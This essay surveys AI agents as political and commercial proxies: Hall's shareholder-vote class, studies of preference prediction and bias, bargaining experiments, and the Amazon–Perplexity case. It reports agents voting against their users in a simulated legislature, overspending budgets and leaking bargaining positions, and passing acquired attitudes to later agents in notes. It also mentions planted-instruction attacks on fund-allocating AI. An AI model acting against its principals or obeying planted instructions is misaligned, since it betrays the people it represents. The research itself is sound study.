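Politicians already receive letters written by chatbots. A personal agent could also watch what a politician does, recommend how its user should vote, or cast the vote itself. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, has developed this idea further than most and has tried it with a class of students.

### Watching the people who represent us

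Hall starts from an old weakness of representative government. Voters have no time to check on the people they elect, so a politician can follow his own ideology, make deals with special interests or do very little. Few people attend school board meetings, so a small, extreme group can take them over, Hall said in an interview for Gilson (2026), *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*.

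His remedy is what he calls "political superintelligence", meaning AI tools that help citizens, politicians and institutions understand the world, weigh trade-offs, contest power and act more effectively. He does not expect it to end conflicts over values. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026), an essay from his research lab, divides the work into three layers:

- **Information:** AI helps voters and governments understand issues. Hall compares this to the printing press, and cites research that heavier newspaper coverage produced better-informed voters and harder-working legislators.
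- **Representation:** everyone has an automated delegate that follows council meetings, comments on draft rules, tracks elected officials and suggests how to vote.
- **Governance:** binding rules stop the companies that own the AI from controlling everyone's delegates. At present these companies write their own principles and can rewrite them tomorrow.

Hall discloses that he earns consulting income from Meta, which sells Muse, though he says his writing is independent of that work.

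Buterin made a related proposal in February 2026 for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members vote on how to use shared funds. Few members can study every proposal, so each would have a personal language model that handles routine votes and, MEXC reports, brings only the key issues to its owner. Buterin does not want one AI in charge and calls "AI becomes the government" dystopian, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*. He had earlier warned that people would use planted instructions to extract money from any AI that allocated funds (CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*). With separate agents, an attacker has no single target unless most of the agents run on the same model.

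In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe an AI proxy that would learn its user's views and ask when it was unsure. Ballots could then carry hundreds of questions. More speculatively, millions of proxies could debate and vote in a single legislature. Schneier and Sanders think this could help people who are always outvoted in their district.

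### Informing, advising and acting

These proposals combine three roles that need different evidence.

| Role | Who decides | Main failure | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | The voter, using facts the agent gathers | The facts are wrong or slanted | Users know more afterwards, and people on opposing sides find the summaries fair |
| Advising | The voter, after a recommendation | The recommendation reflects someone else's views | It matches what voters choose after studying the question, whatever their politics |
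| Acting | The agent, within limits | It votes or lobbies against its user's wishes | It matches its user's considered choices almost as often as the user would repeat them |

People already use chatbots for the first role. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT before the November 2026 US midterm elections. ChatGPT replied that it should not tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates on criteria he chose.

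A summary can steer a voter even without a recommendation. For Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a journalist asked Claude about a Californian ballot measure on campaign finance. Claude said it gave candidates more funding choices, whereas the journalist, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was about the influence of big money. Neither description is false, but they would probably attract different voters. David Rand of Cornell University suggests asking several models the same question and looking into any differences.

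A model's advice can go wrong because of the sources it can read. When Hall's lab asked models how to vote in Japan, all of them recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-of-centre users. Japan's main news outlets block AI models from their content, but the party runs a large newspaper with open archives. Hall also found that AI could reproduce professional advisers' recommendations on shareholder votes quite well, but that small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed the AI's recommendations.

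Acting for a citizen includes lobbying as well as voting. An agent that comments on a draft regulation has less power than one that votes, because an official still makes the decision. But the official will assume that the user holds the opinion in the comment, so a fair minimum test is whether the user would sign the comment after reading it.

### Thirty students and ten shareholder votes

Hall tested the third role with a class of thirty undergraduates, using real shareholder proposals (resolutions that a company's investors vote on). Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, which Hall wrote with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes the results.

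1. Before the class, each student voted yes or no on ten proposals. Nobody told them that the answers would later serve as a test.
2. In class, each student discussed their voting philosophy with an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.
3. The software saved the student's answers in a file and put that file in the agent's instructions. The class did not retrain the model itself.
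4. Each agent voted on the ten proposals, and Fleming's program compared its votes with the student's.

On average the agents matched their students 62% of the time, compared with the 50% Hall would expect from guessing. Two agents matched on all ten.

The students invented their own methods. One of the two with the perfect agents noticed after about twenty questions that her agent kept returning to subjects she had already covered, so she asked for ten questions it expected her to find hard. The other told his agent to challenge his answers until he could defend them. Others wrote detailed rules for each subject, let the agent choose all the questions, or had it infer their values from the newsletters they read.

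Hall puts the odds of two perfect scores from coin-flipping at about 1 in 4,600. That would fit a class in which about 22 agents were scored, but for thirty agents the odds are nearer 1 in 2,500. Coin-flipping is also an easy standard to beat. If every agent had a 62% chance of being right on each vote, a class of thirty would produce two or more perfect scores only about 3% of the time, so the two agents with perfect scores were probably better than average. But the students chose their own methods, so the result can't show whether the method helped or the two students were easier to predict.

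The 62% match rate has other limits. A program that always voted yes would match a student who supported seven of the ten proposals 70% of the time, so the agents should have to beat a simple rule like that. Hall also did not ask students to vote twice. If they would have changed 15% of their answers a week later, even an agent that knew them perfectly would have matched only about 85% of their votes. Ten proposals, one class and one small model are weak evidence that better agents would succeed or would fail.

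Knowing a student's opinions was also not enough once the agents had to deal with each other. In a later class, Hall gave each agent 100 tokens to buy votes on the three most divisive proposals in a simulated legislature, while the students could only watch. One agent voted against all of its student's preferences without giving a clear reason, and another gave way on the proposal its student cared about most. Many spent tokens on votes that were already going their way. Hall concludes that an agent also has to know how strongly its user holds each view and what the user would trade away. He stresses that he does not yet know how much the rules of his simulation shaped the result.

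### Better predictions and what they miss

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports better results from a larger test. It used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians had made between pairs of policies from the two main programmes in the 2022 presidential election. After training on the choices of half the participants, the best model predicted the other half's choices correctly 77% of the time, and several others did so about 70% of the time.

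He also used a harder baseline than coin-flipping. It assumed that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat it in 21 of 24 comparisons, so they had learned something beyond party loyalty. But all six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without one.

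The models were given only facts such as a person's age, sex, education, location and political leaning. Two people with the same profile would get the same prediction, even if they disagreed. This limitation matters less for estimating what a population wants. The choices of a 5% sample alone explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with all participants, and adding a model's predictions raised that to about 75%. The method looks more promising as an aid to polling than as a personal delegate. On a ballot of ten questions, an agent that is right 77% of the time would get all ten right for only about 7% of its users.

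Agents also make people look more alike than they are. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where agents debate for absent users. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulated people's views on regulation followed their ideology more closely than real people's did. An agent with this bias could misrepresent a conservative who wants stricter rules for banks.

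People may not notice when an agent misrepresents them. For *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in Britain build agents to state their preferences about household energy. Ten strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, but on new questions the agents' answers ranged from nearly complete disagreement with their users' answers to full agreement. The agents never chose "neither", though people sometimes did. Fell argues that helping to build the agent made people trust it too much, partly because they had mostly seen it succeed. Most people know elections better than energy tariffs, so voters might more easily notice when an agent misstates their political views.

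### Errors that lean one way

An agent that makes random mistakes does less damage to an election than one whose mistakes favour one side. Suppose 51% of voters oppose a measure, everyone votes through an agent, and the agents are right 77% of the time. If mistakes are equally common in both directions, 50.5% of the votes go against the measure and it still fails. Now suppose the agents record 25% of opponents as supporters and 21% of supporters as opponents. They are still right 77% of the time, but the measure passes with 51.5% of the vote.

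No single user could detect such a lean, because an agent that is wrong a quarter of the time looks much the same whichever way it leans. A provider could introduce one deliberately with a single update to millions of agents, or accidentally through its training data, as with the Japanese newspapers. Hall's lab also found that agents given repetitive, thankless tasks adopted the attitudes of aggrieved Marxists more often, and passed them on in notes to later agents. Hall has not yet shown that these attitudes change the work the agents do.

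Outside auditors could detect a political lean by testing agents with volunteers from both sides. Distinguishing a 21% error rate on one side from a 25% rate on the other would take about 1,700 volunteers per side, which is affordable for a national election. Auditors would have to repeat the test after every update. Hall asks whether an agent would file a complaint against the company that makes its model. A legal duty of loyalty would require it to, and auditors could check by having agents file such complaints and counting how many arrive.

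Competition between models is another possible safeguard. Gudiño-Rosero argues that being able to switch between models reduces the risk of manipulation, and Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* argues that AI in a democracy should spread power instead of concentrating it. But switching helps only users who have noticed a problem, and all the models in the Japanese test made the same recommendation.

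### Opinions that form in argument

Even a perfectly accurate and neutral agent would need its user to have opinions it could represent. Schneier and Sanders point out that people form their political preferences through education, discussion and debate, so they may stop forming them if agents do the debating. Hall's students often did not know what they thought. He cites Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his effort. An agent that exercises judgement for an undecided user may replace the user's values with its own.

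This happened on a small scale in Fell's study, where some people preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. They may have learned from a better argument. But Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that a chatbot can make people more confident without teaching them more about the world. Political campaigns are already trying to persuade voters through AI conversations. One Democratic firm has sent more than 3 million AI-written texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The article also cites one study in which short chats with AI shifted views more than political advertisements typically do, and another in which chatbots became less accurate as they pushed harder.

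The best reply is to have the agent argue with its user. Beth Simone Noveck of Northeastern University suggests using AI to question one's own views and prepare for conversations with neighbours. In Hall's class, one agent worked out that a student cared most about transparency, which he had never put into words. Hall admits that at other times the students seemed to be letting Claude do the thinking.

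Researchers could test whether agents steer people's opinions or help them think by randomly giving volunteers agents built on different models. If each group's opinions drifted towards its own model's answers, the agents would be steering people. If the groups became better informed but kept their disagreements, the agents would be helping them think.

### A record of what someone believes

An agent needs sensitive information to represent a citizen well. Hall's legislature suggests that it must know which beliefs its user would give up under pressure, and a campaign, an employer or a hostile government would value the same information. People share sensitive details easily. Some of Fell's participants insisted on adding their political affiliations or health conditions, even after he reminded them that these were sensitive. Campaigns that use AI to text voters can already receive full transcripts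 of the conversations, and most American states don't require them to disclose that the texter is an AI.

To protect DAO members, Buterin would run their agents in secure hardware, or across several computers that can process the data together without any of them seeing it. Members would also use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, to prove they are entitled to vote without revealing who they are or how they voted. These measures would make it much harder to punish someone for a vote. They would do less against bribery, because a member could sell a vote by letting the buyer write the agent's instructions. A polling booth prevents this by making each voter choose alone.

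### Whether the result would count

People who lose an election usually accept the result because they believe the winners' supporters really voted that way. Low and colleagues worry that agents could quietly distort a decision while giving the appearance of broad participation. Their platform let users correct anything their agent had said, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion, so the lack of a correction can't count as approval.

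Schneier and Sanders reply that people already leave most public decisions to institutions they can't see into. That is true, but citizens can vote out the officials who run those institutions, and they would be handing that vote to the agent. Britain lets people who can't reach a polling station appoint another voter as their proxy, usually someone who knows them and whom they can ask afterwards what happened. The argument for agents is stronger for people who don't vote at all. An agent that is right 77% of the time would bring the result closer to what they want than not voting does, provided its errors don't favor one side.

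Hall wants to start with shareholder votes, DAOs and school boards, where mistakes do little harm. He notes that JPMorgan is already building an AI system to vote on behalf of clients with $7 trillion in assets. A DAO could check its members' agents continuously by asking each member to vote personally on a random tenth of the questions, before seeing the agent's choice. With 1,000 members and 20 votes a year, that would give 2,000 comparisons without relying on members to look for mistakes. The organisation could ask some members the same question twice to learn how often people agree with themselves, and withdraw the agents' right to vote if the agents matched members' votes far less often than that.

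## Does giving everyone an agent spread power?

The case for giving everyone a capable agent assumes that agents will make ordinary people stronger relative to states and companies. Ball, the OpenAI employee who wants high-stakes AI actions traced to a responsible person, thinks people could lose their power even while elections carry on as usual. An agent that voted exactly as its user wished would achieve little if votes no longer constrained the people in power.

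### What rulers have needed from everyone else

Every government so far has needed soldiers, police and officials to obey it and taxpayers to fund it. Soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd, and taxpayers could refuse to pay. Ball fears that autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres will remove this dependence, so that governments no longer have to bargain with their people. Drago and Laine raise a similar worry in *The Intelligence Curse*.

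Ball wants a balance in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest, rather than power spread as thinly as possible. The balance fails if one company controls the technology or if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands of people. He can therefore support wide access to agents and still accept narrow limits on a few serious risks, though he has not yet worked out where those limits lie.

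Ball's argument is weaker support for giving everyone an agent than it might seem. The soldier had power because he could withhold something the ruler needed. A personal agent helps its owner appeal a fine or organise a boycott, but it doesn't make the ruler need the owner any more than before.

Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a worst case that he doesn't present as a forecast. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes three ways in which AI could magnify inequality:

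1. A few AI companies absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and can punish a country or a rival firm by cutting off its access.
2. Wealthy and powerful people stop depending on workers and soldiers, so they lose their reasons to support public schools or an income for people whom AI has replaced.
3. People put less effort into learning skills that AI already has, so they fall further behind it.

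The first problem depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leading companies, but Carvalho notes that the other two do not. Cheap agents for everyone would therefore help with the first problem but not the second. They might make the third worse, because someone whose agent writes every letter gets less practice at writing.

Carvalho relies on reasoning and historical comparison, and nobody can yet measure how much a government depends on its people. But replacing even some police officers with machines could shift power toward a ruler, because one who needs 10,000 loyal officers instead of 100,000 can choose them more carefully.

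### Who can change or withdraw an agent

How much power an agent gives its user also depends on who controls it.

| Arrangement | Who can change the agent's behaviour | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Muse or one of OpenAI's dots | The provider | The provider, or a government that gives it an order |
| OpenClaw with a company's model | The user changes the software and the company changes the model | The company can cut off its model, but the user can connect another |
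| OpenClaw with a downloaded model | The user | Nobody from a distance |

Muse alone has millions of daily users, so the first row probably describes most people who have an agent. Users can lose access, as Anthropic's customers did when the company disabled two models after a government order.

Users may not notice a change in how an agent behaves, or may find that a setting doesn't do what it promises. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports a lawsuit filed in November by two Californians, who allege that Perplexity's Comet browser kept recording which websites they visited after they had switched the recording off. One had used it to research medical conditions and the other legal strategies in child custody proceedings. Perplexity had not responded when the report appeared. If the allegations are true, the setting did not give users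 the control it appeared to offer.

### Who gets the most from agents

OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026) says that about one in six internet-connected people use ChatGPT every week. Most of them do not use it as an agent. In a sample of individual accounts, 30.4% of messages were about work, and in 45% of those (about one in seven of all messages) the user wanted ChatGPT to do something, not just answer a question or express an idea. The sample leaves out company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, so it understates how much work people delegate.

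The gap between the companies that use AI most and typical companies is widening. In June 2026, firms in the top 10% by AI use generated 8.3 times as much output per active user as firms in the middle 10%, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI attributes the gap less to access to the models than to training, tools and redesigned work. Large organisations can usually afford more of all three than a household can.

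These are the company's own figures, and they count text produced, which may include a lot of waste. OpenAI warns that if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents, AI could deepen the advantages they already have. Access rules can also favour institutions. OpenAI's vetting programme for cybersecurity reserves its highest tier for organisations. Ball's idea of balance could justify that rule, but the rule still leaves individuals with weaker tools.

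### When unequal agents bargain

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested what happens when one side has a better agent. They had nine language models negotiate, as both buyer and seller, over 50 products chosen at random from a set of 100 real ones, including cars, electronics and homes. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, and the two sides had up to 30 rounds to agree.

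Zhu and colleagues measured the disadvantage of having a weak agent by comparing 39 deals that every pairing of agents had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from list price | Price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
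| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

If the same percentages held for a car that two strong agents would price at $30,000, a buyer with the weakest agent would pay about $630 too much, and a seller with that agent would lose about $4,200.

The list price probably explains much of the difference. A strong buyer's agent got only about 6% off, so a weak one that paid the list price would not do much worse. Sellers have no such protection, and a weak seller's agent can keep lowering the price to the wholesale cost or below. Ordinary people also sell things, including used cars and, above all, their work, usually without a published price. Zhu and colleagues did not test wages, but the result suggests that a job applicant with a weak agent could lose more than a shopper with one.

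Some agents also broke their instructions by overspending. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Many agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the list price. Agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. Average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points between the budgets that produced the best and worst deals, partly because a tight budget rules out expensive deals. Someone whose agent can see a healthy bank balance might therefore do better by giving it a low limit. Outside the laboratory, Muse apparently gave away Matt Robb's bargaining position in much the same way.

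Within one family of models, larger versions got better deals in both roles. People who follow Buterin's example and run a small model at home for privacy may therefore get worse deals when it bargains with a company's larger model.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation may differ from real negotiations and that they did little to improve the agents' instructions. The prices in the table also mostly reflect homes, since the average deal was worth about $1.4 million. The models are now old, so the gap between a cheap agent and an expensive one may have changed. Researchers could find out by randomly giving people who want the same kind of used car a free agent, a paid agent or no agent, and comparing what they pay.

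### Whether Amazon may shut agents out

Even an agent that its user fully controls is not much help if websites block it. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is an early test of whether they may. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer, but when a user asks its assistant to shop on Amazon, it sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out of its store, but Perplexity chose not to label the assistant's visits, which would have let Amazon block them.

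In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon under an anti-hacking law. An appeals court suspended the order and then overturned it on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for the court that the law punishes "whoever" gains access to a computer without authorisation. He reasoned that the assistant is a tool and not a person, and that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so the user had accessed the store. Amazon's interpretation could also have exposed ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

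According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, no federal appeals court had ruled on whether users' agents may enter online platforms before Amazon's case against Perplexity. On 10 September, the court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling is narrower than it sounds. Smith wrote that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) advises websites not to rely on anti-hacking laws where the AI company's own systems don't communicate with the site. Muse's browser runs on Meta's computers, which do communicate with the sites it visits, so the decision may not protect Muse.

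Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, with a message that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see users' passwords. Amazon also says shopping apps should respect a store's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which it accuses of misleading the appeals court.

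At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the judge dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, without deciding who is right (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

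Amazon has a fair complaint about unlabelled software that signs in to customers' accounts, but its evidence of actual danger was weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells its own AI agents and shows shoppers advertisements that an outside agent can ignore. But if Muse won, its users would still depend on a large company, because Meta would control their agent.

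### Being able to leave a provider

One remedy is interoperability, meaning common standards that let one company's agent work with another company's services. OpenAI supports a related measure that would let people move their data and their agents' stored knowledge and routines to a competitor. Now, someone who leaves a provider may have to teach a new agent everything the old one learned. If moving were easy, a provider that made its agent worse would lose customers.

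Researchers could test this remedy by asking 500 volunteers to switch providers and then giving the old and new agents the same twenty errands. The remedy works if the new agent does about as well within a few days and if users actually leave after an unpopular change. A button that exports a file would not show either of these things. Switching would not help if every provider made the same change, whether by choice or by government order. The exported file would also hold much of a person's private life, so thieves would want it.

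Carvalho would also change competition law to focus less on consumer welfare and more on limiting how much of the economy a company controls. A regulator who looks mainly at prices might let one company supply everyone's agent if the agent was good and cheap.

### A right to bring one's own agent

Banking offers a precedent for requiring companies to give their customers' agents access. Since 2018, European rules have required banks to let authorised companies access a customer's account if the customer agrees, and more than ten million people and businesses in Britain now use such services.

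A similar law for shopping could require the largest online stores to admit any agent that identifies itself, proves that it acts for a customer and limits how often it contacts the site. The identification rule would address one of Amazon's complaints. Signed delegation, as South and colleagues propose, could address the other, because the agent would not need the customer's password. A store could refuse an agent on security grounds only if it held its own agent to the same standard. Legislators would have to set these rules, because Smith's ruling leaves Amazon's terms of service in place.

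Amazon's comparison with restaurants is a good argument for exempting small businesses, which may not have the staff to deal with agents. It is a weaker argument for exempting a store so large that many sellers and customers can't easily avoid it. The right should also exclude private messages, or it would undo Signal's screenshot block.

A regulator could test the law by having shoppers run the same 200 errands at each large store every month, some by hand, some with the store's agent, and some with an outside agent. If outside agents completed nearly as many errands and their users paid no more, the right would be working. The regulator should also watch whether stores raise prices for everyone to replace lost advertising income.

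### Models that no company can withdraw

A government could also pay for models that anyone may use. In 2025 Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with published weights and training data. Nobody can withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded. A person without a powerful computer still needs someone to run the model. If the state runs it, the state can watch its citizens or cut them off, which Ball would want to prevent. It would be safer for the state to pay for training and let libraries, universities and companies run competing copies.

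Carvalho wants advanced countries outside the United States to build their own AI systems, mainly to preserve the balance of power between nations. A Swiss system could protect a Swiss hospital from a decision made in Washington, but it could not protect Swiss citizens from their own government.

A public model would probably also be weaker and less secure than the best closed ones. A government could test whether a public model is good enough by having volunteers rely on it for a week without commercial agents. It should count how many of their usual errands still succeed and repeat the bargaining experiment to see how much worse their deals are.

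### An allotment of computing

Giving people computing power would make agents cheaper to use. OpenAI proposes credits for new businesses, and access to agents through schools, libraries and employment programmes. A broader scheme could give every adult a monthly credit to spend with any provider. At £5 a month for each of Britain's roughly 55 million adults, it would cost about £3.3 billion a year. Much of that money would go to companies such as OpenAI, so the proposal also serves the company's interests.

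Credits would help most with tasks in which nobody is competing against the user. For example, a tenant could have an agent explain an eviction notice and find the deadline for a reply. Equal credits set a minimum but do not stop richer people from buying more. In a dispute over the rent, the landlord could buy ten times as much computing, and the negotiation experiment suggests that the quality of each side's agent would affect the price.

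A government could introduce the credits by lottery and compare 10,000 people who received them with 10,000 still waiting. It could count the benefits each group successfully claimed, the bills they reduced and the businesses they started. If the first group did better, that would show that credits help people do more. To learn whether credits changed the balance of power, researchers would have to check whether people with credits won more disputes with landlords, employers and public offices after the other side had also adopted agents.

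Governments can also stop paying for credits. Carvalho doubts that a wealthy minority would support a basic income once it no longer needed workers, and the same doubt applies to free computing. He would strengthen democratic institutions, for example by choosing some legislators and minor officials by lottery. These members would not owe their seats to campaign donors, and some would probably depend on the credits themselves. A country would have to make such changes while its government still needed the cooperation of its voters, soldiers and taxpayers.
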